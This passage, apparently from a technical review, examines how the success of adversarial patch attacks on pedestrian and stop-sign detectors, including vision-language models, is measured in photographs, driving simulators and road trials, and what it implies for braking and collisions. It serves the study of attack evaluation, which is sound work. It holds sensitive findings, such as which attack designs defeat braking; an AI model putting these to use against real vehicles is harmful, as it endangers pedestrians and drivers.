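More seriously, a low conditional ASR does not mean that a model finds many people. InternVL3-2B's conditional ASR of 35.4 percent is slightly better than the 38.7 percent for YOLO26s, a small conventional detector. But without any patch, YOLO26s found the person in 75.5 percent of the Waymo images and InternVL3-2B in only 27.6 percent. Conditional ASR measures the errors that the patch adds to those a model already makes, so it should be reported with the clean detection rate and the size of G.

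InternVL3-2B found the person in about 276 clean images (27.6 percent), but in 305 images with the grey square. So in at least 29 images, it found the person only when a grey square partly covered them. Small changes to a hard image may be enough to change its answer. Liang and colleagues say that the conditioning prevents ordinary localisation errors from counting as successes, but it may not do so for such a model. If a model found people at random in half of the images, it would miss about half of those it had found behind the grey square when shown any second patch, even a harmless one.

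Adding another harmless patch, such as a square of a different colour, to the images in G would measure this effect. The share of people the detector no longer detected would be the baseline for the adversarial result.

### Omission, substitution and displacement

Liang and colleagues divide the failures in conditional ASR into three kinds that add up to the total:

- **Omission:** the model returns no valid box.
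- **Substitution:** the model returns a box that fits the patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5 with it.
- **Displacement:** the model returns a box that fits neither the person nor the patch.

The table gives results for four of the eleven models. The last column gives the possible range of practical ASR on the same images. Each image contains one person, so every omission counts as a success under that metric, but no substitution does because the patch lies on the person. Displaced boxes may or may not touch the person, and the paper doesn't report how many do.

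| Model and images | Conditional ASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement | Possible practical ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s, main test | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 72.8–78.3% |
| YOLO11s, Waymo | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 81.5–86.1% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny, main test | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% | 49.4–60.2% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny, Waymo | 62.1% | 8.8% | 16.6% | 36.7% | 8.8–45.5% |
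| InternVL3-2B, main test | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 56.7–57.7% |
| InternVL3-2B, Waymo | 35.4% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 29.5% | 4.6–34.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, main test | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% | 0–18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, Waymo | 39.7% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 38.8% | 0–38.8% |

How partial boxes are counted hardly matters for YOLO11s, because nearly all its failures are omissions. It has a large effect for Grounding DINO Tiny on Waymo, where the total is almost the same as in the main test, but most of the failures now involve a box, and practical ASR could be as low as 8.8 percent.

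Liang and colleagues link the type of failure to how a model formats its output. InternVL3-2B begins each box with a marker, so an attack that suppresses the marker removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B outputs coordinates as ordinary text even when it can't locate the person, so the attack can only move the box. This explanation fits the main test well, but it doesn't account for why InternVL3-2B kept producing boxes on Waymo.

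The wording of the prompt also changes the results. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9.2 percent of the images under the prompt used to make the patch, and on 42.7 percent under another prompt with the same meaning. For LFM2.5-VL-3B, rewording the prompt lowered the failure rate from 14.3 percent to between 1.3 and 2.3 percent. Rewording the prompt can therefore change the failure rate more than switching models does.

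The confidence threshold affects both the total number of failures and how they divide among the three kinds. Grounding DINO Tiny's conditional ASR in the main test falls to 4.5 percent at a threshold of 0.1, so most of its omissions must have been well-placed boxes with low scores.

A stricter IoU threshold raises the attack success rate (ASR) mainly for models that still return a box, but an ASR measured at a threshold as strict as 0.9 is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. In tests by Huang and colleagues, even plain grey clothes had an ASR of 97.52 percent on YOLOv2 at that threshold.

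Liang and colleagues did not try IoU thresholds below 0.5, which would have shown how many displaced boxes still covered much of the person. They also ran both threshold tests only on the main test's 331 images, so it is unclear whether a lower confidence threshold would detect the people missed on Waymo.

### Harmless box or dangerous box

The person in the earlier example has a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high. If a patch of 50 × 50 pixels is in the middle of it, a box that fits the patch exactly has an IoU of 2,500 / 20,000 = 0.125 with the person's box.

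| Detector's output | ASR at an IoU of 0.5 | Practical ASR | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | Success | Success | Omission |
| Box on the patch | Success | Failure | Substitution |
| Box on the upper 45 percent of the person | Success | Failure | Displacement |
| Box on a lamp post, away from the person | Success | Success | Displacement |

The sharpest disagreement is over how to count a box on the patch. Under practical ASR, the attack has failed because the detector still reports something where the person is. Liang and colleagues call this substitution arguably the more severe of the two failures that leave a box. The model's attention is then on an object the attacker carries, and the box is no larger than the person's, so any distance a system infers from its size will be wrong. They also point out that later software can't easily tell a wrong box from a right one, whereas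 a missing box is visible.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because an empty result is clearly an error only when a person is known to be present, and every test image contains one person. On a real street, an empty result usually means that nobody is there. Software could recognise a missed person only if it had other evidence of one, such as an earlier frame or a reading from another sensor. The same evidence could also expose some wrong boxes. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* argues that anomaly-detection software is likely to flag a box that is absurdly small for its object.

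The argument that a car would brake anyway has a gap as well. Braking depends on how far away the car's software places the pedestrian, and some systems estimate this from the height of the box. Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *ShrinkBox*, tested such a system with a backdoor attack that shrinks the boxes around cars. The average error in distance rose from 1.67 to as much as 5.51 metres, which is more than the length of a typical car. In one example, the shrunken box had 34 percent less area than the original. If it lay wholly inside the original box, its IoU was 0.66, so it would have been a true positive at a threshold of 0.5. Neither ordinary ASR nor practical ASR would have counted it as a success. (The study's claim that mAP hardly changes is less impressive, because it scored the attacked boxes against labels that it had also shrunk.)

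For a pedestrian, the effect could be larger. If estimated distance is inversely proportional to box height, a box on the upper 45 percent of a person makes them appear 2.2 times as far away. A car that should start braking 15 metres from the person would start at 6.75 metres. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and ignoring any delay, it needs about 5 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 8.8 metres from 40 km/h, so the partial box would cause a collision at 40 km/h but not at 30. A car that measures distance with lidar might brake on time in both cases.

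Attacks on tracking software provide some evidence that a wrong box can be worse than none. A tracker links detections from frame to frame and usually keeps an object for a while after its box disappears. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) compared attacks that only make the object vanish with attacks designed to mislead the tracker about where the object is going. The misleading attacks succeeded in all 20 video clips with as few as three attacked frames, and their success rate was three to four times that of the vanishing attacks. However, they chose the false position deliberately, whereas the displaced boxes that Liang and colleagues found were a side effect of trying to suppress a detection. A box that jumps about at random may do less harm.

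Neither Cao and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues connected a detector to software that controls a car, so both positions rest on assumptions about what the car would do. Detector results alone cannot test these assumptions. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), for instance, a driving system produced false stop-sign detections during an attack by a single pedestrian, but these detections never made the car stop.

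A simulation could settle the question without a patch by replacing the detector's output. In otherwise identical runs, the driving software would receive a correct box, a box on part of the person, a patch-sized box, a box beside the person, or no box. The outcome would be the share of runs in which the car hits the pedestrian, which *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) already uses to measure attacks on pedestrian detection. The runs would need to cover several speeds, with and without tracking, and with distance taken from either the box or lidar.

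If partial boxes led to about as few collisions as correct ones, Cao and colleagues would be right to count them as failed attacks. A wrong box would be worse than none only if it caused more collisions than an empty output. If collisions increased steadily as the box shrank, no single cut-off would be suitable. The study of unmanned stores already has a graded measure for hiding attacks, 1 minus the overlap between the attacked box and the original. If overlap means the share of the original box that remains, the box on the upper 45 percent of the person would score 0.55.

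## Simulated scenes and physical trials

A patch pasted into a photograph stays the same from one test to the next, but in a driving simulator or on a road, the camera moves, so the patch changes in size, angle and brightness from frame to frame. In some tests, a car also reacts to the detector's output.

### Four counts from a driving simulator

Armory is a software suite for testing machine-learning models under attack. Its *metrics package* sorts a detector's results into four counts. By default, it uses only boxes with a confidence score above 0.5, and a box matches an object if their IoU is above 0.5.

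- **True positive rate:** the share of labelled objects with a fitting box of the right class.
- **Misclassification rate:** the share of labelled objects with a fitting box of the wrong class.
- **Disappearance rate:** 1 − true positive rate − misclassification rate.
- **Hallucinations per image:** the number of boxes in an image that fit no labelled object.

If the detector boxes only the upper 45 percent of a person, the person counts as a disappearance and the box as a hallucination. Under the documentation's wording, a stop sign given both a right and a wrong label counts in both of the first two rates, which would make the disappearance rate too low. A second box that fits the same object doesn't change any of the counts, so the counts are not quite enough to calculate precision.

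Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* reports these counts for scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The results below are for an undefended detector using a street-level colour camera, under two patch attacks, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch.

| Image set and attack | mAP | True positive rate | Misclassification rate | Disappearance rate | Hallucinations per image |
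|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, none | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 3.97 |
| Development, Robust DPatch | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Development, Adversarial Patch | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 22.16 |
| Test, none | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 4.10 |
| Test, Robust DPatch | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 4.80 |
| Test, Adversarial Patch | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 42.55 |

On the development set, Adversarial Patch reduced correct detections by 13 per 100 objects and added 18 false boxes per image. If every image contained ten labelled objects and no duplicate boxes, precision would fall from about 0.62 to 0.21. On the test set, Robust DPatch reduced correct detections by 17 per 100 objects, a larger reduction, but added less than one false box per image. It lowered mAP by only 0.07, compared with 0.22 for Adversarial Patch on the development set.

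Adversarial Patch raised the disappearance rate from 0.19 without an attack to 0.32. The net loss was 17 percent of the objects that the detector had found and labelled correctly before the attack. The two sets have only 31 and 20 test items, and their true positive rates differ by 0.07 without an attack, which is more than half the drop caused by the patch.

*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) used the same counts and simulator and found an even clearer split. Under attack, mAP fell from 44.67 to 19.33 percent, while the true positive rate only fell from 52.74 to 51.64 percent. Hallucinations rose from 0.81 to 7.2 per image. Against an attack built to get past it, the paper's defence brought mAP back to 38 percent, mainly by removing false boxes, and raised the true positive rate by only about one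 point.

False detection boxes often lie on the patch itself. In *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) put a patch in the corner of photographs, away from any person, and measured AP for people. One patch lowered AP from 76.13 to 10.56 percent. When they excluded the false boxes on the patch, AP was 74.36 percent, so the patch hid few people. With a patch from another attack, AP was about 59 percent whether or not they counted those boxes, so that patch did hide people elsewhere in the picture.

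The split varies by scene. In Armory's overhead views, Adversarial Patch raised hallucinations from 3.1 to 56.1 per image but also cut the true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.19.

### Patches on real road signs

The scenes and target objects in a simulator are all artificial. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) instead put digital patches on 14,651 real road signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how the camera angle and light would change the patch's appearance. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a printed patch.

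To compute ASR, they take the signs the detector detects without the patch and measure the share it misses or mislabels with the patch. They also report mAP and the false negative rate, using a confidence threshold chosen on separate images without patches. For comparison, they ran a simpler test like those common in earlier papers. It used one drawn sign per class, pasted at random onto street scenes and rotated by up to 15 degrees.

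The table gives the ASR on both benchmarks, in percent. The small patch is 10 × 10 inches, and the large one is a pair of 10 × 20 inch patches. "Retrained" means the detector's training data included attacked images.

| Detector | Small, drawn signs | Small, real signs | Large, drawn signs | Large, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
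| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, retrained | 43.9 | 5.1 | 98.8 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, retrained | 73.4 | 12.7 | 98.9 | 64.3 |
| DINO, retrained | 22.6 | 0.1 | 52.7 | 4.3 |

The simpler test always overstates the attack's success, but by varying amounts. With the small patch on drawn signs, the retrained YOLOF looks as weak as the ordinary Faster R-CNN. On real signs, its ASR is less than a third as high. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between the two tests' results across classes of sign. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the ASR by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

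The paper concludes that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed, but this depends on the size of the patch. The large patch defeated all three ordinary detectors on more than 80 percent of the signs, and earlier physical attacks used patches of about that size. The paper also understates the effect of the small patch in this version of the benchmark. Its text reports that the false negative rate rose by 8 to 12 points, but its table shows rises of 23 to 32 points for the ordinary detectors.

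### The same scene for every attack

Photographs of real scenes cannot show two attacks under exactly the same conditions, so Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) returned to CARLA in *PADetBench*. They applied patterns from 23 published attacks to simulated cars, people and signs, and ran 48 detectors on the results. For each attack in the main tests, they rendered 7,200 images, covering every combination of three objects, ten weather conditions, sixteen viewing angles, five distances and three places. They also rendered clean and random-noise versions as controls. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly uses grey, white and noise patches.

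In PADetBench, Lian and colleagues define ASR as the relative drop in a standard metric, rather than as a count of successes. The calculation is like Nguyen and colleagues' percentage drop in mAP, but Lian and colleagues mainly use mean average recall at an IoU threshold of 0.5, arguing that an attack aims to make the detector miss objects. The choice of metric can greatly change the ASR. For the attack in Feng and colleagues' tests, the relative drop is 57 percent with mAP and 2 percent with the true positive rate, a form of recall. Because PADetBench's main results use recall, an attack that only adds false boxes would have an ASR of zero in them.

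The paper also calls the 0.5 in these metrics a confidence threshold, and it averages over values from 0.5 to 0.95 to capture attacks that lower confidence scores without hiding the object. These values are usually IoU thresholds. If they are here, the average would show whether the boxes fit less well, not whether their confidence scores fell.

Attacks on cars reduced detectors' average recall by up to 50 percent, while attacks on people reduced it by less than 20 percent. Lian and colleagues suggest that patterns for cars are designed to work from all sides, while those for people are usually flat patches that work under particular conditions. The attacks were often weaker than in their original papers, which Lian and colleagues attribute to newer detectors and more varied scenes. The benchmark reuses finished patterns instead of making a new one for each detector, so most of its results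 show how well an attack transfers to a detector it was not made for.

### What a physical success rate counts

In a physical trial, someone prints the patch, films it and runs the detector on the video. According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, researchers often judge such an attack by the number of frames in which it works. The attack success rate then depends on where the camera was during filming.

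*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* examines this effect with full-size printed stop signs carrying patches from earlier attacks. The signs were filmed from the road at distances of 45 to 4 metres, with at least 400 frames in each distance band. These are the detection rates for YOLOv2 and an attack called RP2.

| Distance | Detected, ordinary sign | Detected, sign with patch | ASR |
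|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four bands) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The published overall ASR of 71.2 percent is the average of nine distance bands. Five of those bands lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 did not detect the sign even without the patch, yet they contribute 55 of the 71 points. The patch reduced detection only within 10 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the sign slightly more often with the patch than without it.

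The same sign could produce very different attack success rates depending on where the clip starts. For a car approaching at a steady speed, the rate would be about 74 percent if the clip starts 45 metres from the sign, 34 percent if it starts at 20 metres, and 15 percent if it starts at 10 metres. Counting only distances at which the detector finds the ordinary sign would remove most of this variation.

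Distance also changes how the patch appears in the image. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) notes that distance blurs the pattern and that part of it may fall outside the picture at close range.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how angle and lighting affect a printed patch indoors, placing it beside household objects and using YOLOv3 as the detector. The patch still worked when turned up to about 40 degrees around two axes, but failed beyond about 20 degrees around the third. When bright light overexposed the picture, the patch had no effect and mAP returned to its no-patch level. Digitally brightening the picture did not weaken a digital patch in this way.

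Coloured light produced the largest gap between physical and digital results. Schack and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.40 under a real coloured lamp and 0.14 when they matched the colour digitally. They describe this as a discrepancy of about 64 percent in patch performance, but that percentage is the gap divided by the physical mAP. If mAP without the patch were 0.90, the patch would have lowered it by 0.50 under the lamp and 0.76 digitally, so its physical effect would be about a third smaller than its digital effect. The scene had only about six objects, so one or two detections could account for the whole gap.

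Some trials report mean confidence instead of ASR. Mean confidence can rise under attack if it covers only the frames in which the detector still detects the object.

### One hundred frames from five clips

If an attack succeeds in 80 of 100 independent frames, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ASR is about 71 to 87 percent. But consecutive frames show the same patch from nearly the same place in the same light, so if the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next.

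The standard correction uses the number of frames per clip, m, and the correlation between frames in the same clip, ρ:

effective number of frames = total frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 100 frames come from five clips of 20 frames and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 100 frames then give about as much information as 10 independent frames, and the interval widens to roughly 49 to 94 percent. Even this interval is optimistic, because five clips are too few to estimate the correlation well.

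Making the clips longer adds little information. With the same correlation, five clips of 200 frames are still equivalent to only about 10 independent frames, whereas 50 clips of two frames are equivalent to about 67. The 400 frames in each distance band of the stop-sign study came from a single video, so at this correlation they would be equivalent to about two independent frames. They give a precise detection rate for that video but can't be used to estimate how much the rate would change on another day or another road.

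*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) samples 8 to 12 frames per approach, half a second apart. This spacing probably reduces the correlation between frames, but the number of approaches still limits what the test can show. The paper also reports how many frames in a row the attack succeeds on, which matters because driving software can often fill in a short gap.

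Hingun and colleagues say that physical trials are usually too small for statistical conclusions and show only that an attack can work. Researchers can at least avoid false precision by reporting the ASR for each clip and calculating the confidence interval from the variation between clips.

### From missed frames to failed braking

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* also tested how the stop-sign attacks would affect a car's driving, by feeding the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with software for tracking, planning and control. The five combinations of attack and detector had per-frame ASRs between 5.2 and 71.2 percent. None made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each speed tested (25, 30 and 35 mph). Ten runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 28 percent.

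The attacks failed mainly because they worked at the wrong distance. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was already tracking the sign reliably before the car reached the braking point.

The team then made three new versions of RP2 and tested them at 25 mph. The middle column shows the attack success rate over the distances that matter for braking.

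| Version of RP2 | ASR, all distances | ASR, braking distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Version A | 74.2% | 54.7% | 9 of 10 |
| Version B | 78.6% | 67.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Version C | 87.8% | 84.6% | 10 of 10 |

Version A raised the overall ASR by only three points, but the car went from always stopping to almost never stopping. The ASR over braking distances rose by 22 points and is a much better guide to the outcome.

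The effect of an attack also depends on the rest of the car, including how hard it brakes and how fast it is moving. Another attack, on YOLOv5, made the car miss the stop line in half the runs at 35 mph when the tracker dropped an object after five missed frames and the car braked gently. With hard braking, the car never missed the line. With a T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian from YOLOv3, the car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, five at 30 mph and eight at 35 mph, although the detection rates at each distance were the same at all three speeds.

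The simulation drops detections at random, which may make the attacks look weaker than they are, because long runs of misses are then rare. If the detector misses 9.6 percent of frames independently, six misses in a row are extremely unlikely. But 9.6 percent of 400 frames is about 38 frames, and if those misses were consecutive, a tracker that drops a sign after six straight misses would lose it. Replaying the recorded sequence of hits and misses would avoid this problem.

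*RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) tested unbroken runs of misses on a small robotic car. Once the detector had a stable view of a stop sign, the attack hid the sign from it for a set time. An attack succeeded if the car failed to brake or braked too late. The ASR was 50 percent when the sign was hidden for half a second (7 to 8 frames), 90 percent for one second (15 to 16 frames) and 100 percent for three seconds. Judging by the frame counts, the detector lost the sign for the whole of each attack, so an ASR calculated over the attacked frames would have been close to 100 percent in all three tests. The results table does not give the number of trials. If there were ten for each duration, the 90 percent figure would have a confidence interval of about 60 to 98 percent.

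Production cars may be harder to fool in this way. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put patches from earlier papers on real signs and drove up to them in four commercial car models. The patches had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The overall ASR was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. But at least one existing attack worked every time against a particular car function, so the low average does not mean every car is safe.

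Wang and colleagues think that memory is one reason the attacks failed in commercial cars. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. With ten independent moments and a 90 percent chance of success at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so a 10 percent chance at each moment gives it a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent chance of success overall. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. Memory may not explain all the failures in the commercial cars, because the patches may also have transferred poorly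 to their unknown detectors.

Attacks can also change a car's behaviour without hiding anything. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested cars that share lidar data, in a simulation where the attacked car reacted to every frame. False data made the car brake for no reason on 9 of 12 roads and lose about half its speed within a second. In another test, the attack shifted the reported position of a stopped vehicle out of the car's lane. In 4 of 10 cases the car braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. This supports the view that a misplaced box can be dangerous, though here too the attacker chose the false position. With so few runs, the 95 percent intervals are wide, at about 47 to 91 percent for false braking and 17 to 69 percent for late braking.

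Simulated cars deviate from their route even without an attack, so a test over a whole drive needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that combine vision and language, subtracts the deviation in a clean run from the deviation under attack. The average difference over several consecutive steps must exceed a limit, so a brief wobble does not count. In tests where the model does not control a car, the paper counts a success if any one of a set of attempts works, so adding attempts can raise the attack success rate but cannot lower it.

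*Dynamic Deception* measures attacks separately by frame and by drive. The frame-level measure is the number of stop-sign detections divided by the number of pedestrian detections. At the drive level, an attack succeeds only if the car comes to a complete stop, and the paper reports the ASR over ten runs. It compares attacks with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability that a difference at least as large would occur by chance. With ten runs for each attack, 0 successes against 5 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but 0 against 4 is not. The paper also applies the test to detections in individual frames, where the numbers are much larger. The test assumes that detections are independent, so correlation between frames can make a chance difference look significant.
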